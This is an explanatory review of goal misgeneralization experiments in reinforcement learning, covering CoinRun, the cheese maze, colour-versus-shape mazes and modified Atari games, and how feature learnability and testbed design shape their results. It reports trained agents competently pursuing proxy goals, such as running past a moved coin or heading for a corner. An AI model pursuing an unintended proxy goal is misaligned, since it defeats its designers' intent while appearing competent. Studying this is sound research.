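# How the Relative Learnability of Features Shapes Goal Misgeneralization Experiments

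## How a testbed makes two goals indistinguishable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what the designer wants, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make rewarded behaviour more common. This can go wrong through goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent learned to reach a coin at the far right of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the far right.

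A goal in this sense is a summary of behaviour. If an agent moves through mazes efficiently and always ends up in the same corner, "go to the corner" describes its behaviour well, whether or not the agent wants anything. An incompetent agent gets stuck or wanders. Langosco and colleagues consider competent pursuit of the wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

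Most goal misgeneralization experiments share a design. The designer picks two features of the environment, such as an object's type and its position, and makes them perfectly correlated, meaning that they agree in every training episode. The feature the agent should follow is the intended feature, and the other is the proxy. After training, the designer runs a separating test, in which the two features point to different places, and observes which one the agent follows. One feature is usually easier for the network to learn, so the choice of pair can largely determine the result in advance.

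### One reward, two goals

In an invented example, an agent moves one square at a time through a small grid whose walls change every episode. A red key is always in the same square at the top of the grid, the north corner. The agent starts in a random square and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the key, which ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to learn the goal "go to the key".

Two reward functions fit this world. One pays 1 when the agent's square holds the key, the other pays 1 when the agent's square is the north corner. In training these are the same square. So for any policy π (a rule for choosing actions), the expected total reward V comes out the same:

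V_key(π) = V_north(π)

The equality holds for every policy, good or bad, at every stage of training. An algorithm that learns from reward would therefore make the same adjustments if the designer had meant "go north", and more training of the same kind would not separate the two goals. Which goal the agent learns must depend on other influences, such as the structure of the network, its starting weights, the form of the images and the training method. Researchers call the combined effect of these influences inductive bias.

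For the separating test, the designer moves the key to the south corner. An agent that goes to the key has generalized as intended, while one that goes north has misgeneralized. If the agent bumps into walls, it has lost its skill, and the test provides no evidence about its goal.

If the designer had written "north" in the notebook as the intended goal, the same agent behaving in the same way would be judged the opposite way. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this about another of their agents, which trained on a yellow line and later chose a yellow gem over a red line. That choice is misgeneralization only if the designer meant lines. "Go to the red thing" and "go to the only object in the grid" also fit the training episodes perfectly, so the two named goals are not the only candidates. For the coin agent, Langosco and colleagues had to run further tests to distinguish "move right" from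 "move to a tall, left-facing wall".

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize the design in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never penalizes pursuit of the proxy. A maze is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. Suppose a share α of training mazes and a larger share β of test mazes are distinguishing, and training may stop up to ε short of the best possible return. They prove in their first theorem that if α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training, is optimal for the proxy in the test, and falls more than βC short of the best return under the true goal.

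In the key world α is zero, so the theorem applies even to flawless training. If nine in ten test mazes move the key, and ignoring it lowers the score by more than 0.5 each time on a scale from 0 to 1, the average shortfall is more than 0.45. But the theorem only establishes that a policy with this shortfall exists among those that training could produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, so a designer cannot use the result to predict whether training will produce the agent that goes north or the one that goes to the key.

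### What the network receives

A person looking at the grid sees a key and a corner, but the agent's input is numbers. In the maze studies, it receives a small picture at every step, 64 by 64 pixels in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) and 128 by 128 in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Each picture consists of three grids of values between 0 and 255, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. A pure red key has the value 255 in the red channel and 0 in the others, so on a black floor it is visible only in the red channel. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow key shows up in two channels, and a network can learn to find it through either. People have no conscious access to the separate channels, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out, so "yellow"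 may be a poor description of what the agent has learned to detect.

The picture goes into a convolutional network. Its early layers apply the same weights to a small window at every position in the image, so a detector that responds to a red key in the north corner also responds to one in the south corner. Later layers combine these responses into a probability for each move. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), runs many episodes and adjusts the weights so that moves that led to more reward than expected become more probable.

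Convolutions seem likely to favour the key over the corner. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write that convolutions make location harder for a model to use. Their example is a network without convolutions that learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. When the researchers controlled for location, the network's accuracy fell to chance. They say a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut.

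Yet the coin agent had a convolutional network and followed position, so a designer who reasoned from the architecture alone would have predicted the wrong feature. One likely reason is that an agent has to produce moves, and "keep going right" is a short rule about moves that needs the picture only for obstacles.

The result also depends partly on chance. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, which for Ramanauskas and Şimşek were the starting weights and the particular mazes the agent trained on. Two runs that differ only in the seed can earn the same training reward but behave differently in the separating test, because nothing in training pushed them to agree there, so each trained agent counts as only one sample.

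### What "easier to learn" can mean

Learnability is an umbrella term for how readily a network comes to use a feature. It depends on the network and the training method, so the same feature may be easier for one agent to learn than for another. The term covers several narrower concepts, which don't coincide in the key world.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish predictivity from availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct answer or the reward in training. The key and the corner are equally predictive here because the testbed is designed so that each always marks the rewarded square during training. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of its predictivity. A designer can change one without changing the other. For example, a key drawn twice as large fills more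 pixels but is just as reliable. When two features were equally predictive, their image classifiers tended to rely on the more available one.

Availability is distinct from reliance, which is how far the trained model's behaviour follows a feature when features conflict. In the key world, reliance on position could be the share of test mazes in which the agent goes to the north corner and leaves the key alone. Availability is supposed to help explain reliance, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence that "north" was more available is that the agent went north. The designer therefore needs a measure of availability that does not come from the separating test.

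Decodability is the accuracy with which a simple classifier, called a probe, can read a feature from a network's internal activity. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze a network, showed it labelled images, recorded the activity of one layer and trained a single linear layer to predict the labels from that activity. They found that colour, shape and texture were already readable above chance in untrained networks, so a designer can measure decodability before the first training episode. The probe needs its own set of pictures, in which objects and positions vary independently. On pictures from the training mazes, a probe meant to find the key could succeed by finding the corner, so its accuracy would not show which of the two features it was reading.

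Models don't always use the features that can be read from them. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied this problem in language models, where probes recover rich grammatical information but the models' answers often rely on cruder cues. They considered how easily a feature can be read, as well as how accurately. A classifier may learn to detect both whether the word "dog" occurs in a sentence and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", but the first is easier to detect. Extractability is this ease of reading a feature from a pretrained model, and they measure it by description length, where shorter means easier. The same contrast exists in the key world between "something red is here" and "something red and key-shaped is here".

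Brown and Young use another term, salience, for how strongly a feature of the training goal drives an agent's later choices. They infer it from how the agent behaves in mazes with pairs of objects, where the training objective does not constrain its choices. Salience is therefore closely related to reliance and cannot replace a measurement taken beforehand.

### Where the question came from

In 2019 Evan Hubinger published a list of possible experiments on inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model ends up with the objective its designers trained it on. One was to train an agent where several simple, obvious objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives diverge, to find out which ones models tend to learn under which conditions. He suggested varying the model's capacity and inductive biases to see whether the learned objective changed.

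A second proposal that year gave a concrete example, in which an agent learns to solve mazes where a green arrow marks the end. The designer then puts the agent in a larger maze, with the arrow somewhere other than the end. The agent may go to the end, go to the arrow, or fail altogether. One reader wrote that he was unsure which of the first two was supposed to be correct. Hubinger guessed that models would tend to learn proxies that are easier to optimize for and simpler to specify in terms of the input. He wanted environments that contained proxies with and without those properties, so that experiments could show whether he was wrong.

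He also worried that the demonstration might be trivial, because nobody should be very surprised when a model follows the unintended one of two rewards that were built to be identical in training. He preferred a natural environment in which proxies arise on their own. A commenter went further, arguing that so many objectives fit any training set that ordinary training will almost inevitably produce a wrong one, and that knowing which one does not help much. That view is reasonable if the aim is to show that misgeneralization can happen, but it is much weaker when people use testbeds to compare training methods or to estimate how often agents misgeneralize, because the rate they measure then depends on which pair of goals they chose.

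Langosco and colleagues based one of their mazes, with cheese in a fixed corner, on Hubinger's idea. They also describe two conditions they consider necessary for this kind of failure. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills. If the walls and starting square were fixed in the key world, the agent could memorize one sequence of moves, and moving the key would show only that it repeats the sequence. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training and diverges from it in the test. They regard both conditions as easy to meet, since almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee failure. They expect most cases to depend on whether the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm prime the model to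 learn the proxy.

In their account, models tend to learn the proxies that are easier to learn. A proxy may rely on features that are simpler or that the model's biases favour. It may also be denser than the intended objective, meaning that it gives a signal more often. For example, "get further north" gives a signal at every upward step, while the key gives a signal once. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced creatures more concerned with food and love than with the number of their descendants.

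This list covers proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. The reverse case deserves as much attention. If the intended goal, the red key, is easier to learn than the proxy, the agent will go to the key wherever it is, and the designer will record a success that is due only to choosing an easy goal.

People are not very good at telling which feature is easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues retell an unpublished story they heard from Nicholas Rawlins about rats that had learned to navigate a complex maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and once the researchers controlled for odour, the apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared. The researchers had been testing for the cue they could see, while the rats had an easier one. The designer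 of the key world runs the same risk with an agent that receives three grids of numbers. A slightly brighter floor tile in the north corner could guide the agent as well as the key does, and nobody watching the screen would think to list it.

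## Position against object in CoinRun and the cheese maze

The coin experiment and the related cheese experiment both test whether an agent learns to pursue an object or a place. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first described them, and the same group published a revised version in 2022 using the newer term "goal misgeneralization". Both games come from Procgen, a benchmark in which a program generates the levels so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few.

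In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by touching a coin at the far right. In the maze game, a mouse starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The original game can put the cheese anywhere, but for the experiment the researchers always put it in the top right corner.

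Each agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one GPU. The agent's convolutional network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. PPO uses the critic's estimate to judge the actor's moves. The agent receives one image at a time and has no memory.

To separate position from object, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable point, and the agent usually ran past it to the far right. In the maze, the mouse likewise ignored the moved cheese and went to the corner.

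The CoinRun agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, which can distort the count of how often it sought the coin. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a retrained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent, used to measure how often agents pick up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%, so the coin itself explains less than four percentage points of the retrained agent's result. In one level, the retrained agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it. An agent trained with a method meant to correct the problem got the coin in 65.42% of levels, almost ten points above the baseline, and went back for it in the same situation.

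### How many exceptions it takes

Koch and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, and tested them all with the coin always in a random place. They counted failures of objective, in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level, and failures of capability, in which it dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

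Objective robustness failures became rarer as the share of randomly placed coins rose. In a comment on the group's forum post announcing the results, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, adamShimi pointed out that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. If the percentages refer to levels, 2% is about 2,000 out of 100,000.

Failures of capability became more common over the same series. adamShimi guessed that agents trained with a few random coins learn that they need to do something more complicated than go right, but don't become competent at it. An agent that dies early has no chance to run past the coin, so part of the fall in failures of objective could come from agents playing worse. A cleaner measure would count only the runs that reached the coin or the end of the level.

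In the maze, the group loosened the correlation differently, by training fifteen networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, and letting the cheese appear anywhere in the top right n × n squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later examined these networks. Those trained with n = 1 and n = 2 did not go after cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares, while those trained with larger regions sometimes did.

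At n = 2, the cheese is often outside the exact corner square, so the cheese and the corner are in different places far more often than the coin and the end of the level are in the 2% CoinRun run. Yet the CoinRun agent changed a lot and the maze agent hardly at all. A likely reason is that following the proxy loses less reward in the maze. A mouse that heads for the corner when the cheese is one square away wastes a step or two, while an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level loses the whole reward. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, the margin C by which the proxy falls short matters as well as the share of levels where it does.

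### Why position won

Koch and colleagues suggest that agents in both games learned to pursue the position rather than the object because the policy for reaching the position, moving as far right as possible, is simple in terms of actions. They built their maze with the yellow gem to show that agents also choose between features when neither is a position.

adamShimi objected that reaching the top right corner of a maze is much more complex than always moving right. The mouse has to find a way through the walls, and the route may lead left or down for a while. He accepted that the corner only needs to be simpler than the cheese, but thought the size of the difference might matter. If the proxy is only slightly simpler, a few well-chosen examples might be enough to correct the agent. He also noticed that CoinRun fits this idea badly, since the difference there could be large and yet very few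 random coins corrected the agent.

Part of the difficulty is that the action-simplicity explanation combines several advantages that position may have over an object.

Position may be easier to perceive than the coin. The CoinRun screen follows the agent, so for much of a level neither the coin nor the end wall is visible. An agent without memory then has nothing to move towards and needs a default direction, whichever goal it is learning. When the coin appears, the agent can reach it by continuing in that direction, so there is little pressure to learn what a coin looks like.

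Position may also be easier to turn into actions. An agent that has located a coin must still work out how to reach it from above, below or behind, whereas moving right is the same action in every picture. Most of this advantage disappears in the maze, because the agent needs a route through the walls to reach either the cheese or the corner. But the corner, unlike cheese that can be anywhere, is always in the same general direction from the start.

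Position may also bring reward earlier in training. At first, the agent moves almost at random. In CoinRun, a rewarded episode necessarily contains more movement to the right than to the left, so PPO can raise the probability of "right" in every picture before the network has learned to detect anything. Similarly, a mouse that gets from the bottom left of the maze to the top right has moved up more than down and right more than left. This partly answers adamShimi's objection. The full route to the corner is complex, but a tendency to go up and right is easy to learn and already helps.

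The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* defends an explanation based on simplicity alone. It argues that "go to the end" takes fewer parameters to specify than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so more settings of the network's weights produce it, and training is more likely to find one of them. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. CoinRun cannot distinguish between these explanations, since going right is both the simpler policy and probably the one the agent learns first.

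In Keys and Chests, another of Koch and colleagues' games, the proxy is collecting keys rather than reaching a place. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. One reason Koch and colleagues suggest is that collecting keys is a less sparse objective than opening chests. Frequent feedback could explain this behavior, but a simple direction of movement cannot.

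For the revised version, the group also examined the actor and the critic separately. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept moving right.

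So the actor's behaviour fits "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall". The critic never chooses a move, so action simplicity cannot directly explain why its estimates follow the wall instead of the coin. Ease of perception may explain this better, because the wall is also a visible object and is much larger than the coin.

### Whether the network represents the coin

If the network did not represent the coin, the agent could not go to it, and we would not need to explain why it preferred the end of the level. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO agents in CoinRun that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had already made mistakes. Further investigation suggests that the internal state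 does not represent the coin at all.

jbkjr and Langosco got a less definite result. They used tools from an earlier interpretability study of CoinRun, which attribute the critic's estimate to parts of the picture and sort the network's activity into features. On ordinary levels, the coin received positive attribution, and one feature appeared to detect coins. On levels with a moved coin, the coin generally received no positive attribution, and coins turned up in several features together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They concluded that the model was sensitive to the coin in some way, but could not tell how. They also ran the earlier study's own model on levels with moved coins, and it ignored them too.

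Jacob Hilton, who led that earlier study, agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. He was more cautious about the interpretability results. The model had trained on one version of CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a slightly different version, so more had changed than the coin's position. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the altered levels both to select features and to measure attribution, so they could have left out a coin feature whose attribution had weakened. The tools also illustrate each feature with the pictures that activate it most, so coins can dominate the illustrations even when the feature gives them only a small weight.

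Hilton also commented that if the coin feature contributes less on the altered levels, the early layers may be detecting the coin less strongly, or the later layers may be giving it less weight. He expected a mixture of both. Only weaker detection would be a failure of perception, and a probe like the one Hermann and Lampinen used could measure it.

### What sent the mouse to the cheese

The maze network is easier to interpret. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the n = 5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters and was trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate.

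The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. This is far from the complete preference for position in the maze with fixed cheese, because corner and cheese were not perfectly correlated in this network's training. The cheese had varied over a region of up to 25 squares, so a mouse that went to the corner and ignored the cheese would often have missed it.

To find out what decided each case, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that the mouse reaches the cheese from properties of the maze. Three distances had stable effects:

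log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

Here a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, b is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and c is the straight-line distance between those two. All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as any of these distances grows. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact sizes of the coefficients, because the distances are correlated.

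The model predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so it made a little over a third fewer errors. Dropping variable a lowered accuracy to 75.9%. Dropping either b or c alone kept it above 81%, probably because each can largely replace the other.

In a companion post, two members of the team, Peli and Alex, explain why c is interesting. If the mouse valued cheese and corner at fixed amounts and preferred to get them sooner, only the number of steps should matter. An effect of straight-line distance would mean that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is close in a straight line, even if a wall makes the route long. But the evidence for this effect is weak, because leaving c out lost no accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. They are more confident about b, because they could edit mazes to lengthen the route while keeping the straight-line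 distances the same, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese.

The network clearly represents where the cheese is. In a layer about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, out of 128, whose activity follows the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could often make the mouse go to a chosen part of the maze by changing one of the layer's 32,768 values. So trouble perceiving the cheese is unlikely to be the main reason this mouse goes to the corner.

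The post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. High activity in one channel there makes the mouse go up. When the cheese was in the training region and this channel was highly active, the route to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes with high activity, but this was usually the way to the corner. A similar channel for "go right" was just as poor a guide to the cheese. When the cheese was outside the training region and this channel was highly active, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, which led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%.

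To test whether the "up" channel caused the behaviour, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. The network thus locates the cheese at an intermediate stage, but some of its later direction signals still point to the corner. This supports the idea that position was easier to turn into actions. The author's self-described wild guess is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then partly relearned to go to the cheese, and kept some of the older habit because nothing was left to remove it once the mouse succeeded every time in training. If so, early reward matters too. A researcher could check this guess by running the separating test on copies of the network saved during training.

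None of this applies directly to the standard CoinRun agent. It was trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so it was under much less pressure to develop anything like the eleven cheese channels.

### A readable policy and simplified Atari games

Researchers have to infer a neural network's policy from experiments. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that people can read. It is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the squares in the agent's 3 × 3 view that leads to a move. They tested it on DistShift, a small grid world from the MiniGrid collection where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves.

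The tree earned an average reward of 0.939, close to the 0.951 of an ordinary neural network. But it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, both the tree and the neural-network agents got stuck. After they retrained the tree with random positions, it recognized the goal and walked to it.

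Marton and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization, but it is a borderline case because the agent trained on a single fixed layout and got stuck in the test. The example is more useful as direct evidence about action simplicity, because the tree earned nearly full reward with a rule for moving that does not depend on the goal's position. The agent's small view probably contributed. It sees only nine squares, so it cannot use the goal to choose its moves until the last few steps, much as the CoinRun agent cannot use a coin that is off the screen.

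In Atari's Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good proxy for the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the two heights over 100,000 frames of play by a random agent. The trained agents completely outplayed the opponent but could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent from view.

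Maps of which parts of the picture mattered to these agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, suggesting that they were following the ball properly. The coin attributions in CoinRun call for the same caution, since a highlighted object may have little effect on the agent's actions.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games with a set of modifications called HackAtari. Most of the changes make a game easier or hardly alter it. For example, the cars stand still in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, and the shields in Space Invaders move sideways by one or three pixels. People who had practised the original games scored higher on 13 of 15 modified games, while the agents trained on pixels mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than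 half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

These figures show that agents often depend on details that people ignore, but most of the figures do not show which goal an agent was pursuing. A lower score could mean that the agent competently followed a proxy or that it could no longer play competently. Pong is the only one of these games that has a measured correlation between the intended cue and its substitute, and even there the substitute is a source of information about the ball rather than a rival goal.

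The Atari results help with the question of perception. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen, including their positions, instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, and the best of them, which use decision trees, lost only about 20% overall. But changes to the gameplay still caused large losses in most games. In Pong, agents of this type also relied on the opponent's paddle, even though they received the ball's position directly. So the paddle's larger size on the screen cannot be the whole explanation.

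### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A designer could change each of position's three advantages in CoinRun separately while keeping the coin at the end of every training level. Drawing the coin several times larger would make it easier to perceive. Mirroring half of the levels, so that the agent starts at the right and finds the coin at the far left, would remove the simple action. "Move right" would then no longer fit every episode, though "go to the end" still would. Starting the first training episodes right beside the coin, on either side of it, would remove the early advantage, because the agent would get reward before it had practised running in one direction.

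All combinations of these changes give eight training conditions, and each needs many random seeds. If agents trained on mirrored levels went to the coin in the separating test while agents trained on ordinary levels ran past it, the simple action would be the likely cause. If only the larger coin made a difference, perception would be the likely cause. The changes are not perfectly independent, because an agent in a mirrored level has to look at the picture to find out which way to run, so mirroring also makes position harder to perceive. A marker on the screen that always points towards the end of the level would reduce this problem.

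The maze allows a simpler comparison. One group of agents trains with the cheese in one of the 25 squares of the top right region, and another with the cheese in one of 25 squares scattered over the whole maze. Only the first group can earn reward by generally going up and right. If the second group goes to the cheese wherever it is, then agents learn to go to the corner because the cheese is always in the same direction, not because of the number of cheese positions.

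## Colour against shape in mazes retrained with many random seeds

Koch and colleagues built a gem maze in which the goal object appears in a random place in every level, so the agent has to recognize it by its colour or shape, which always occur together in training.

In both versions of this experiment, the agent usually followed colour rather than shape. In the 2021 preprint, the agent trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it almost always went to the star. In the version that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, the agent trained on a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 runs they counted.

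The two versions use different shapes, but in both, yellow is the training colour and red is the alternative. The evidence that agents prefer colour to shape therefore came from a single pair of colours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried other colours and got different results. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

### Objects too small to see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first reran the published version with its original code and noticed a fault in the images. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and in the largest ones a square is two or three pixels wide after shrinking. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. When visible, the objects covered one to four pixels.

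This can create an apparent preference in the test. Suppose an agent has no preference at all. It goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. If the gem is visible with probability g and the line with probability l, the agent picks the gem with probability

P(gem) = 1/2 + (g − l)/2

With g = 0.8 and l = 0.5, that is 65%, so an indifferent agent would seem to prefer the gem by almost two to one. An agent that goes to the gem whenever it can see it would pick the gem in 80 to 90% of levels, depending on how often both objects disappear together. The published figure of 89% is near the top of that range. This calculation is rough because it ignores objects the agent runs into by accident, but it suggests that visibility explains only part of the apparent preference for the gem.

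The fault presumably also made the yellow line invisible in about half of the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine for those levels, such as following the left wall. A line of one to four pixels also has hardly any shape to learn, while a single pixel is enough to show its colour. So colour was probably easier to learn in the original maze partly because the pictures were so small.

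Two smaller flaws were that the gem and the line were slightly different shades of yellow and that the red line had a few yellow pixels.

### A smaller maze and a hundred agents at a time

To remove these differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze. It is always 5 × 5 squares, so each square is about 12 pixels wide in the agent's view and the shapes are visible. It has no dead ends, because in a dead end one object can block the only way to the other. They also redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, with a value of either 0 or 255 in each colour channel. In the test, reaching either object ends the episode.

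A training run now took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents for each experiment. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and only the random seed differed between agents in the same experiment. All the agents then played the same 1,000 unseen levels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill by average episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent that moves at random takes about 96. The average can mislead, because an agent that solves 60% of the levels in 4 steps and runs into the 500-step limit in the rest averages about 200, which looks worse than random. They rarely saw such agents.

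The researchers measured preference as the share of levels in which the agent reached one object before the other. Because an agent can reach an object by accident, they also tested one with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore count 80% as a full preference for one object, 20% as a full preference for the other, and 50% as no preference.

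The first agent they trained reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of levels, which on this scale is a full preference for colour. This figure isn't comparable with the 89% in the published version, because how often an agent reaches the other object first by accident depends on the size and layout of the maze.

### The same agents with three different lines

The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line in mazes with the game's usual textured backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested them with a yellow gem and a line in one of three other colours.

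With a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. With a green line, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents kept their skill in both tests. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, but some lost their skill.

A designer who used a red line would conclude that agents follow colour. With a green line and only one trained agent, the designer could conclude that agents follow either colour or shape, depending on the seed.

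Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the colour channels. On a black background, a yellow line has the values (255, 255, 0) for red, green and blue, so an agent can find it through either the red or the green channel. A red line, (255, 0, 0), appears only in the red channel, and a green line, (0, 255, 0), only in the green one. The yellow gem appears in both the red and green channels.

| Objects in the test | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
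|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem and red line | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Yellow gem and green line | Detects only the gem | Detects both |
| Yellow gem and blue line | Detects only the gem | Detects only the gem |
| Red line and green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

An agent that uses the green channel goes to the yellow gem rather than the red line because it cannot detect the red line. This looks like a preference for yellow over a familiar shape, but the agent never had to weigh colour against shape.

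The table does not show what happens when the agent detects both objects. Both have the value 255 in the channel it uses, so it cannot tell them apart by colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek hypothesize that agents that use the green channel prefer the green line to the yellow gem. If so, the agents must have learned something about the line's shape, or at least its size, since otherwise they would choose at random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation is therefore compatible with agents that know the shape of the goal but can apply that knowledge only to objects they detect.

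### Changing the background

The table makes no distinction between red and green, but the first 100 agents responded very differently to the red line and the green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the textures of the game's backgrounds, where some colours are more common than others, so an object can be easier to see in one channel than in another. Most agents went to the gem rather than the red line, as they would if the textures had led them to use the green channel and they therefore failed to detect the red line.

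To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on a yellow line, using plain black backgrounds in both training and testing. The results for the red and green lines were now much more alike. When the agents had to choose between the two, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels.

Some asymmetry remained. Agents that preferred the red line lost some of their skill in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not. The researchers suspect that the colours of the walls or the mouse caused this difference. Grey backgrounds, which make the lines visible in all three channels, also removed the difference between red and green in the tests with the gem. However, many more agents lost their skill with these backgrounds.

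This comparison comes close to a direct test of availability. Changing the background changed how many agents followed each colour, even though the goal and the reward stayed the same. But the background changed in the test as well as in training, so it may have affected what the agents learned, or only what they could see during the test. Testing agents trained in textured mazes on black backgrounds, and vice versa, would separate the two effects.

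### What the channel explanation leaves out

If the explanation is right, an agent's choice between two coloured lines should predict its choice between colour and shape. An agent that uses green should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with a linear regression on the 100 agents from the black mazes. The R² was 0.56, so the agents' preferences between the two lines account for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the gem and the red line. The researchers had expected a stronger relationship.

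Random variation in the test cannot explain much of the remaining 44%. With 1,000 levels per agent, each preference has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, while full preferences for the two objects are 60 points apart. Part of the 44% may come from fitting a straight line, since few agents can go far above 80% or below 20%. The rest must come from real differences between agents that their choice between red and green does not capture.

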